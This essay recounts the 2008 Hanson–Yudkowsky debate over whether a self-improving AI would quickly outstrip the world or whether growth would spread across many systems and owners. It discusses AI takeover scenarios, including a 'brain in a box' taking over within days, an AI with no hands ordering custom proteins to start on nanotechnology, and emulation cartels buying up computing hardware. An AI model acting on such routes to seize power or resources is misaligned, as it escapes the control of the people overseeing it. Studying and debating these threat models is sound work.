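# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff: an economic and an agentic framing

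## What Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about

The AI-foom debate was an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how machines would come to surpass people. Most of it took place between June and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would likely improve itself until, within weeks or hours, it was far more capable than anything else in the world. The debaters called this sudden rise "foom", which is not an acronym. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many machines and many owners, and thought a lone system was very unlikely to leave the rest behind.

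### The participants and the dates

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's author page *Robin Hanson*. By 2008 he was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main concern there was "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose final goals are good for people.

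Hanson wrote on Midas Oracle that he had been blogging at Overcoming Bias since November 2006. The Alignment Forum's entry *Overcoming Bias* describes it as a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make, with occasional posts on AI. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller joined the debate there as guests. Shulman wrote two posts on what would follow from copying human brains into computers, and Miller wrote one, "Billion Dollar Bots".

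On 31 May 2008, Yudkowsky answered Hanson and other sceptics in *A Premature Word on AI*. Their first clash began on 20 June, when Hanson posted a forecast based on the few occasions when the growth rate of the world economy had jumped. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June that a self-rewriting AI would break with that history, because until now the thing doing the improving, such as the human brain, had itself stayed almost fixed. He called his reply preliminary, and Hanson answered it the same day.

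The main series began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers what would persuade them to invest in an imaginary company that planned to improve its own tools in secret until it could take over most industries. The two men then posted every few days, often daily, into December. Nearly all the posts are in their joint book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which MIRI published as a free download. The book also includes a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

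Some of the book's dates and titles can mislead. "AI Go Foom", the post in which Hanson set out Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it, is dated 10 November but opens with a quotation from a post of 18 November. *Seq Rerun: AI Go Foom*, part of a later LessWrong project to reread the series in order, gives the date as 19 November. That date is consistent with the quotation, so the 10 is probably a misprint. One chapter in the middle of the 2008 sequence dates from February 2010. Yudkowsky's June post first appeared as "Optimization and the Singularity", the title still listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, but the book replaces "Singularity" with "Intelligence Explosion".

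The two met for a live debate on Wednesday 29 June 2011, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. (The wiki gives 30 June, but that was a Thursday.) The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, the people who get the new technology before anyone else, would soon control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it, and the audience voted before and after.

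### The intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky's version of it

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about an idea that came from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and its product "ultraintelligence", now usually called superintelligence.

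The word "singularity" caused confusion, which probably explains the change of title. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had used it for the point beyond which he could no longer imagine the future, because minds smarter than his own would be shaping it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil associated it with accelerating technological change. Yudkowsky meant Good's loop. He told the Jane Street audience that the loop doesn't require any earlier acceleration, because any progress that continues long enough ends in an AI that can do AI research. He also allowed that people with computer implants might run the loop by designing better implants, though he thought an AI rewriting its own code would be fastest.

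Good's argument leaves a great deal open, including how fast the loop would run and whether it would run within one laboratory or across thousands. When Yudkowsky reminded Hanson that the idea was Good's and that many AI researchers believed something like it, Hanson, who wanted a version he could criticise, replied that earlier descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with what economists expect of an argument about growth.

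Hanson eventually summarised Yudkowsky's argument himself, in "AI Go Foom". In his summary, a machine can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself does so faster as it gets smarter and as it can usefully change more of its own parts. A system with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes its rivals, even if it starts behind. With a large enough advantage in growth rate, a single computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky neither accepted nor rejected this summary. In a hurried reply, for which he apologised, he said that an AI which feeds its ideas back into its own ability to have ideas follows a curve that is flat below some threshold and goes "FOOM" above it.

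Yudkowsky stated his own position exactly on 1 December, in "Recursive Self-Improvement". He wrote that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". He was making three claims, about the speed, size and locality of the increase, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

Yudkowsky specified that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. This was how long the rise in AI capability would take once it started, and he gave no date for when it would start.

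Yudkowsky used "FOOM" to describe how far an AI's intelligence would rise, to "way the hell smarter than anything else around". His test was whether the AI could produce, in a short time, technology that would take people decades, probably including full molecular nanotechnology (machinery built to order at the scale of molecules). A highly intelligent machine that could not affect the world would not qualify. He suggested that a program with no hands might start on nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory that delivers within seventy-two hours.

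Locality is the degree to which fast growth stays inside one project instead of spreading to its rivals and the wider economy. In the most local scenario, which Yudkowsky described in the Jane Street debate with the borrowed phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team has a few deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI surpasses everyone else. In the least local scenario, all laboratories and firms speed up together. Yudkowsky observed that most people who rejected the first scenario rejected its speed, while Hanson rejected its locality. Yudkowsky also admitted that his December post had barely discussed locality. The only reason he gave for it there was that the first round of self-improvement could not happen through human brains, since nobody can rewrite a brain.

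### What they agreed on, and the size of the gap

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven things on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree:

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and was worth thinking about already.
2. There were two workable routes to it: writing it by hand, from a few big insights and a great many small ones, or emulating real human brains.
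3. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the reverse of whatever they say.
5. Mathematics and deep insight, probability theory above all, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
6. Long historical trends offer some guidance about the future, though only weak guidance.
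7. Somebody should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

An emulation, or "em", is a working copy of a particular human brain, run on a computer. Its makers would scan the brain in enough detail to model the cells and their connections. They would need to know how to copy the parts faithfully, but not how thinking works. If it worked, the em would think as the scanned person did, but its owner could copy it like any other file and run it on faster hardware.

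Hanson thought brain emulation would succeed before hand-coded AI. He estimated from trends that emulation was two to six decades away, and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coding was many decades from success. Yudkowsky expected hand-coding to succeed first. Hanson considered this a modest disagreement, but it bears on the larger one because an emulation would start with a lifetime of human knowledge, while the hand-coded AI Yudkowsky imagined would start with almost none.

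The AI systems of 2008 provided little evidence for judging these claims. Programs could beat the best people at chess and checkers, and The Technium's *Another One for the Machine* (2008) reported that in August the Go program MoGo, running on borrowed supercomputers, beat a professional who had given it a nine-stone head start. That summer, AI Magazine's *Vol. 29 No. 2* (2008) carried an article by Douglas Lenat, a veteran of the field, titled "Whatever Happened to AI?" Yudkowsky wrote that when researchers of the day pushed on their designs for general intelligence, "mainly nothing" happened.

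Hanson said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance below 1% and said that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

These two numbers are often repeated, but they are less certain than they look. Both come from Hanson. In the reply printed in the book, Yudkowsky objected to being credited with Good's idea and did not dispute the number. But "over 10%" is only a lower bound, and two weeks later he called a fast, local rise "likely", which suggests a probability well above 10%. The two men were also describing slightly different events. Hanson's version has a nearly powerless machine and no warning. In 2013 he narrowed it further, to a cheap and unnoticed machine that might need only a weekend. Yudkowsky's sentence of 1 December contains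 no such conditions. An AI that its makers had watched closely for a year, and that then pulled away from the world in three weeks, would fit Yudkowsky's definition but arguably not Hanson's. This difference may explain some of the gap between 1% and 10%.

Hanson did not dismiss the danger despite the low number. At the start of the Jane Street debate, he said that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should be working on the possibility. He complained that the scenario made such a good story that people neglected other upheavals, such as the arrival of emulations.

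Hanson forecast from past jumps in growth that the next one would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. It now doubles about every fifteen years, according to a figure from Hanson that appears in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. At the slow end of Hanson's range, output would double twelve times in a year, multiplying by 4,096. The same growth would take 180 years at the present rate. When the economist Bryan Caplan announced the e-book on Econlib (2013), he sided with Hanson on the condition that superintelligence came at all, but he was surprised that Hanson found it so plausible, which from Caplan's perspective put Hanson close to Yudkowsky.

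An exchange near the end of the Jane Street debate shows their disagreement most clearly. A man in the audience asked whether a brain running at twenty times normal speed would appear suddenly in one place and lead to a local foom. Hanson said that a team able to run emulations that fast would have an advantage if no other team could do it as cheaply, but that if every team could, the result would be a more productive, faster-growing economy in which no team had an advantage. Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Shulman, which suggested that a seller whose emulations ran just 10% faster than the competition would soon have the whole market. Hanson doubted this because rivals always have many other ways to be better. Yudkowsky then conceded the point for real life, "but only because the market is inefficient".

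## Hanson's case: growth spread across many improving systems

Hanson analyzed machine intelligence as an economist would any new technology. He asked how much it would add to total output and who would gain, and he looked for answers in the history of farming and industry.

### Growth modes

The historical argument comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised over the next two years. A growth mode is a long period in which the human economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. To look for these periods, Hanson used the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, but replaced the oldest ones with newer estimates of prehistoric population. Population is a reasonable substitute for output in the distant past because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The resulting series had 54 data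 points, from two million BC to the present. According to Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to examine output, rather than population, over such a long period.

He then fitted curves to the points. His simplest model adds up four exponentials, each with its own fixed doubling time. The model he preferred uses only three, and joins an old mode *x* to a new mode *y* with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

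C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number *a* controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the two modes add. If *a* is very large, the total is whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sudden. The switch becomes slower as *a* falls towards zero. Hanson's best fit had *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He thought this difference made sense, since farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

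Hanson later gave round figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The doubling times, in years, are:

| | Foraging | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | 230,000 | 860 | 15, after a phase of 58 |
| CES, three exponentials | 224,000 | 909 | 6.3 |
| Round figures of 2008 | 250,000 | 900 | 15 |

The CES fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, while the economy doubles every 15 years. The two differ because, in this fit, the change from farming to industry is still under way, and the new part of the economy overtakes the old part only around 2020.

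To project the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as the earlier ones. In his round figures, farming cut the doubling time from 250,000 years to 900, a factor of about 278, and industry cut it from 900 years to 15, a factor of 60. Dividing today's 15 years by 278 gives a new doubling time of about 20 days, and dividing it by 60 gives about three months.

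In the magazine and in the debate, Hanson put the next doubling time at a week to a month. A week is shorter than his round figures allow, because getting there from 15 years takes a speedup of nearly 800 times. He had probably started from six years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he wrote that the doubling time under industry was still falling towards about six years, and dividing six years by 250 and by 60 gives about nine days and 37 days. But this mixes two estimates of industry's doubling time. If industry really doubles every six years, it is 150 times as fast as farming, not 60 times, and the next doubling time should be between nine and 15 days. The CES model in the 1998 paper, where Hanson did the calculation consistently, gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

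The four-exponential model gives estimates from about 18 days to four years. Hanson had also given a wide range for the next doubling time, one month to four years, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short mailing-list message. The estimate can therefore vary by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on which curve one fits to much the same history.

Two ratios are too few to support a confident forecast. Even if Hanson's main assumption is right, and the next speed-up is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the previous two, each of the three draws is equally likely to be the middle one. The chance that the new draw lands between the other two, giving a doubling time between 20 days and three months, is therefore only one in three. Hanson sometimes added an earlier growth mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. A third ratio would raise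 the chance of the new draw landing within the range of the earlier ones to one in two, but Hanson acknowledged that brain size isn't output.

The foraging figure is also uncertain. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had two population estimates, ten thousand people at two million BC and half a million at some time between one million and 500,000 BC. He placed the second estimate at 750,000 BC. With about four million people at the end of the era, that makes the doubling time close to 220,000 years before the midpoint and close to 250,000 after it, which looks steady. If he had placed it at one million BC, the doubling time would have gone from roughly 180,000 years to 330,000, and growth would seem to slow during the foraging era. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the early eras "pretty poor". He also predicted there that farming would turn out to have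 arrived about as gradually as industry, and welcomed archaeological finds that suggested this. Those finds may support the general idea of modes, but they fit badly with the sudden switch to farming in his 1998 model.

*A note on historical economic growth* presents an alternative to Hanson's reading, in which the same history is a single continuous acceleration. Hanson tested a version of this using a hyperbola, which curves upwards ever more steeply. It missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004, while his four exponentials missed by 1.8%. The comparison somewhat favored the exponentials, which have eight adjustable numbers to the hyperbola's two or three. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that hardly anyone in this literature, Hanson included, measures quality of fit systematically. In a better check, Hanson refit his models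 using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth.

Hanson acknowledged the uncertainty. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of modes stopped, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

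Hanson's forecast is far above what most economists consider plausible. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI, yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and take 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years. The boldest forecast they quote from an AI insider is an Anthropic researcher's, that the economy will double every year in the 2030s. Even the slow end of Hanson's range is twelve times faster than that. Moll and Imas's claim covers a much shorter period than Hanson's, so both could be right.

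### Why the leaders should gain less each time

The doubling time of the whole economy doesn't determine who gets the growth. Hanson expected it to be widely shared, and his argument starts from how complex systems improve. A tractor has thousands of parts, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, and each part relies on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement to one part improves the tractor only slightly. Most useful small improvements come from builders and users rather than research laboratories. An economy has far more parts than a tractor, so it should improve even more smoothly. Hanson noted that no single technology had much effect on the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003.

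Farming and industry were the rare exceptions, so Hanson looked at how much they had benefited the people who started them. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he claimed that early adopters of a new growth mode gain an advantage, but that this advantage has shrunk with each transition. He suggested three causes for the decline.

One cause was the number of generations in a doubling time. If early adopters stay ahead for a fixed share of a doubling time, shorter doublings give them fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. With 25-year generations, the economy doubled every 10,000 generations under foraging and every 36 under farming, and it now doubles in less than one. Hanson admitted that this cause is sensitive to changes in generation length. It could easily reverse for machines, since a program that copies itself in an hour would go through more than 700 generations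 in a month.

Hanson had more confidence in the other two, which he called "relatively robust trends". A new idea spreads only as its holders displace other people, unless groups can share information and copy it from each other. People who depend on one another also find it hard to displace one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal relative to everywhere else. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

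Copying is doing most of the work in this argument, and whether AI is easy to copy is a separate question. A reader pointed out under Hanson's post that anyone can see how a farm or a factory works, whereas the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server. (Whether farming and industry are the right comparisons at all was the subject of another long dispute.)

On 16 November Hanson went beyond leaks and listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor ends up ahead of the others. He had firms making lawnmowers or mobile phones in mind. The lead tends to be wider when:

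- competitors start with unequal resources, or winning once makes it easier to win again;
- whoever seizes a valuable resource first can defend it cheaply;
- competitors work for a long time, or spend a lot, before anyone compares the results;
- quality depends on a few crucial choices more than on many small ones;
- demand is very sensitive to quality, or users want whatever product other users have;
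- the law prevents competitors from sharing standards, information or supplies.

The lead tends to be narrower when firms need each other's products, when information leaks, and when common standards make leaked information easier to use. Antitrust action, deals in which firms own parts of one another and share what they know, and separate niches in which several firms can survive also narrow it. Extra competitors reduce the gap between the best and the second best but increase the gap between the best and the average.

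Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on recursivity and the advantage that builds up from earlier wins. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build up more advantage than a human team that makes its own tools.

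### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson had already chosen a human team for the comparison. It worked for UberTool, the imaginary company in the first post of his joint book with Yudkowsky.

In that post, tool A "aids" tool B if people use A to improve B. Chains of aid can run in a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, the tools improve together in a burst. Hanson thought such bursts usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the world economy's growth rate. UberTool believes it has found another one, strong enough to push its costs far below those of other firms. When Hanson asked what would make the plan credible, Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. Hanson also counted farming among such events, but Yudkowsky thought that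 set the standard too low.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart had many of the details right decades in advance. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any group could have carried out UberTool's plan, it was this one. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools didn't seem to have made it extraordinarily productive, even at making tools.

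Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why UberTool's plan would be reasonable for a small team of AIs if it was unreasonable for UberTool.

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the work of inventing. A word processor helps with typing, he argued, but the hard part of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, and a word processor does not improve the parts of the brain that do this. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Hanson had asked him whether he really believed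 that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one without them in 1950. Yudkowsky thought that the size of the gain mattered less than whether it led to further gains. He compared Engelbart's tools to a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Its makers use the compiler to speed up the compiler itself. It might become 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

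Yudkowsky also calculated how much a company would gain by keeping its tools secret. If the tools make its staff 50% more productive, but the company produces only 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, its progress speeds up by 0.5%, which is easily hidden by ordinary variation. Such a company may as well sell its tools. To pull ahead, it would have to do most of the outside work itself, and Yudkowsky thought this would become possible only if the tool was a mind that could take over more and more of engineers' work.

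Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrative, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. Still, his explanation of the failure is at least as good as Hanson's and overlaps with it a great deal, since both men thought that a tool-making team gets most of what it needs from other people. The Engelbart case is good evidence that clever tools and a head start are not enough, but it is weak evidence about an AI that could do the other people's work, because Engelbart's computers did none of the thinking. Hanson's strongest answer is that an AI project would be in Engelbart's position for most of its life. Until its machine could do nearly all the work that outsiders do, the project would depend on them, and competitors who also used outsiders' tools would improve alongside it.

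### The emulation economy

Hanson expected the next growth mode to come from emulations, or ems. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that a smaller invention would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing equipment much cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a substitute for human workers would affect nearly everything.

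Such a substitute would speed up growth for three reasons. A factory could produce a trained worker far faster than parents and schools can. The price of computing had long been falling much faster than the economy was growing, and the price of workers would fall with it. And as computers took over more of the economy, more people would work on improving them. Machines that could do most mental jobs only as well as a person would be enough, so Hanson's route to explosive growth, unlike Good's loop, does not require machines to get any smarter. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson complained that television writers put a single em into an otherwise familiar world, when ems would disrupt society as much as the industrial or even the farming revolution did.

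Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November, describes how the race to build ems might go. While an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars, nobody pays for it. When the price falls below a billion, dozens of groups try. Most run out of money within a decade, and the others learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group produces an em that is sane and cooperative but very expensive to run. The news brings in enormous investment. Hanson thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead, because he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. The groups then compete to make ems cheaper, finding a few large savings early on and then many small ones. Once ems cost well below the wages of some profession, someone starts selling them because the revenue is too tempting to refuse. Buyers need months or years to adapt. The winners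 might make many trillions of dollars, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not see how anybody would take it over.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the leading group could choose a few people who shared its aims, copy them by the million and buy up much of the world's computing hardware, forming a cartel more united than any in history. He added that companies and armies do keep secrets for months, and that no American or Chinese president who understood what was coming would leave it to a private firm. Hanson answered that profit-seeking firms would pick people for their sanity and earning power, not their loyalty, and that copies would fall out with one another as twins and ideologues do. He also told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He observed, with some justification, that the objections were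 mostly about social science, which he knew better than his critics did. But Shulman's point about governments was also social science, and Hanson did little to defend his assumption of a profit-seeking firm.

A year's lead is also a long time for an em, which would live through a thousand years in that time at the thousandfold speed-up Shulman had in mind. In Hanson's scenario this is not a problem, because the leader has its year while ems are still too expensive to do much work, and several groups have ems by the time they are cheap. This depends on costs falling fairly slowly, but Hanson himself expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first. A group that found those savings in a few weeks could have a large workforce of cheap, fast ems before anyone else did.

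In the magazine article, Hanson had even predicted "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects" among ems. He was writing about which people investors would choose to copy. If docile minds turned out to be the most productive, the workforce might consist of trillions of copies of a few docile people. Many rival firms could use copies of the same person, so this prediction doesn't contradict his view that no project would win everything, though it makes Shulman's cartel easier to imagine.

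Yudkowsky objected that engineers could not make an em a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and that anyone who understood it that well could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first ems would probably copy the brain in far more detail than necessary, so much of the efficiency gain would come from leaving detail out.

### Later restatements

When Hanson read Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence in 2014, he found that it assumed what he had been disputing and restated his objection. Bostrom thought that a single project might well go from roughly human ability to surpassing the rest of humanity combined within days or months. Hanson asked how one project could improve software so much faster than the whole world, which was already trying as hard as it could. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps people outside the project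 nearly as much as those inside. A project that hides its work keeps others from building on it, but also gives up the income from selling it.

Hanson supported this with his view of intelligence, by which he meant an average of ability across many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate modules. To become much better at everything, a project would need thousands of better modules, far more than he thought a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. He compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal, and who imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. The comparison holds if intelligence is like industry, which is the point in dispute. Hanson allowed one exception, for ems. An em that almost works is nearly useless, so the first working one could bring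 a sudden gain.

In his book The Age of Em (2016), Hanson wrote more bluntly that the local explosion looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the passage, which gives fifteen counter-arguments in one sentence. Several concern the history of AI, for example that better algorithms seem to follow better hardware. Others concern brains, for example that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have needed only a small change in the brain. The rest concern research. Hanson argues that it is not vastly underfunded, that most economic progress does not come from basic science, and that most scientific progress does not come from a few geniuses. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cited often gave much weaker support than his confident wording suggested, and Muehlhauser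 agreed.

Hanson kept to this position in later interviews. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that innovation is mostly "lots of little things", so AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning, and he put it at least a century away. According to the summary of Hanson and Richard Hanania's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he told Hanania in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. Hanania wrote in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson nevertheless expects artificial life to rule the earth eventually, and to be unlike us.

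Hanson's estimate of a century now looks much too long. Moll and Imas, who doubt that even double-digit growth is near, wrote in September 2026 that the explosion in capabilities is already happening. But Hanson could be wrong by many decades about when AI arrives and still be right that no single project will get far ahead of the others.

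## Which past events are a guide to self-improving AI

Hanson's forecast assumes that the arrival of machine intelligence will resemble the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky disagreed, and they spent a good part of the debate arguing about whether past events are any guide to something this new and, if so, which ones.

In "Setting the Stage", Hanson described his style as applying standard methods to unusual topics. He had trained in physics and philosophy, but here he relied mostly on concepts from growth economics. Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself, mainly optimization, the process by which natural selection and human inventors find rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. When the two met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization against past growth curves. Yudkowsky wrote that this surprised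 him because he had never thought of it.

### Three kinds of forecasting problem

Yudkowsky explained his reluctance in "The Weak Inside View", posted on 18 November. A forecaster who takes an inside view reasons from the causes at work in a particular case. One who takes the outside view asks how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem, and he described three kinds:

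- Some problems have parts that each behave in a precisely predictable way. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's course before anyone has launched one, so a "strong" inside view gives exact answers.
- Some cases closely resemble many earlier ones, and people tend to underestimate the trouble ahead. Here the outside view is better. Someone planning a building project should ask how long similar projects took, not add up the steps.
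- Some events are new and change the causes behind the earlier record. The outside view then fails, Yudkowsky argued, because people end up disputing which past cases are similar. He recommended a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided.

Yudkowsky counted self-improving AI as new in this sense, so he was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not that a doubling time would fall by half.

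Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He didn't object to people in 2008 extending the trend to 2015, but he did object to Kurzweil's graphs, which continued well past the point at which $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. All the data behind Moore's Law come from the work of human engineers, whose neurons run at the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up, however long the old rate had held, and he said he would be "downright indignant" if such minds made slower progress than people.

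This is a good argument about speed, but Hanson already expected the economy to double in a week to a month. The argument does not show that the gains would stay with one AI. The weak inside view also had no track record. Yudkowsky tried and failed to think of a historical case where a trend and a lopsided argument about causes gave opposite forecasts.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about trends in June. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson predicted a doubling time of about a month whether the next big invention was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ. Yudkowsky would have guessed about seven years for the drugs. Hanson answered that his estimate was not conditional on any particular invention, and that he was unsure which inventions would bring which rates. That is a fair answer, but it makes the estimate less useful for predicting what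 a self-improving AI in particular would do.

### The argument about abstractions

Hanson disliked the choice between "surface analogies" and "inside views". In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that which ones to keep depends on its purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy that goes into the recoil. A hammer and a mask may share a texture and colours, which matters for judging the hammer as wall decoration but not for working out how hard it is to carry. Hanson claimed that economists' concepts suited the creation of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar.

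Yudkowsky commented that nobody could have predicted the dawn of life by comparing it with an earlier event, though someone who understood how its parts behaved might have. Hanson asked whether he had completely failed to communicate. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that it would not be surprising if Hanson had communicated less than he thought, since their lasting disagreement probably rested on intuitions that were hard to put into words.

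Yudkowsky's main objection was that a grouping is never neutral, because it affects which things people lump together when they make predictions. He wrote that to use the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis ...". He wanted to know what justified the grouping. A person can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from knowing that it has killed other people, or from knowing that a chemical in it stops nerves from working muscles. The chemical explanation would hold even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson's hammer examples all assessed the hammer directly, whereas Hanson was drawing conclusions about AI by grouping it with farming.

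Hanson replied that he had a reason for his list. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden rise in growth, caused by stronger feedback, in a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depended mainly on knowledge. Thousands of researchers, he said, had spent decades testing concepts for such systems. Yudkowsky had asked for this kind of reason, and it shows that both men chose their cases by looking at causes. They still disagreed about whether one AI is enough like an economy for the comparison to hold. Philosophers of probability call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, outcomes differ between classes, and the records alone are not enough to determine which class to use.

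### What each list of events suggests

At least five sets of past cases came up in the debate, and they lead to very different forecasts:

| Past cases | What they have in common | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, farming, industry | Sudden jumps in the growth rate | The economy doubles every week to month, and the gains spread |
| The first replicator, the human brain | New ways of finding good designs | One winner takes over |
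| Decades of Moore's Law | Steady work by human engineers | Progress continues at the old rate |
| Engelbart's team | A small group whose tools improve its tools | A head start that comes to little |
| Business plans that promise explosive growth | A plausible story about acceleration | Nearly always a disappointment |

The first replicator was a molecule, or cycle of molecules, that made copies of itself. Yudkowsky thought that something had taken over the world only twice, when this replicator appeared and when human intelligence did. Hanson accepted nearly all of this history, but he explained it by the difficulty of copying, since innovations could hardly pass from life to non-life, or from humans to chimpanzees. The choice between the two lists therefore depends largely on how easily outsiders could copy an AI's improvements.

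Yudkowsky's complaint about groupings also applies to his own list. In June, after Hanson brought up farming, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of it when considering major innovations. He said this revealed something about "the optimization viewpoint versus the economic viewpoint". By his own account, farming supported a hundred times as many people on the same land. Someone can overlook a change that large only after deciding that what matters is how designs are found.

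Yudkowsky then tried to fit farming into his account. Evolution had given people language and the ability to plan, he argued, and they worked out that sowing seeds produces plants. Farming did not itself improve optimization, but it meant that many more brains were at work, even if they were badly fed. Eventually, taxes on surplus crops supported governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. This explanation is reasonable, but he gave it only after Hanson had raised the subject.

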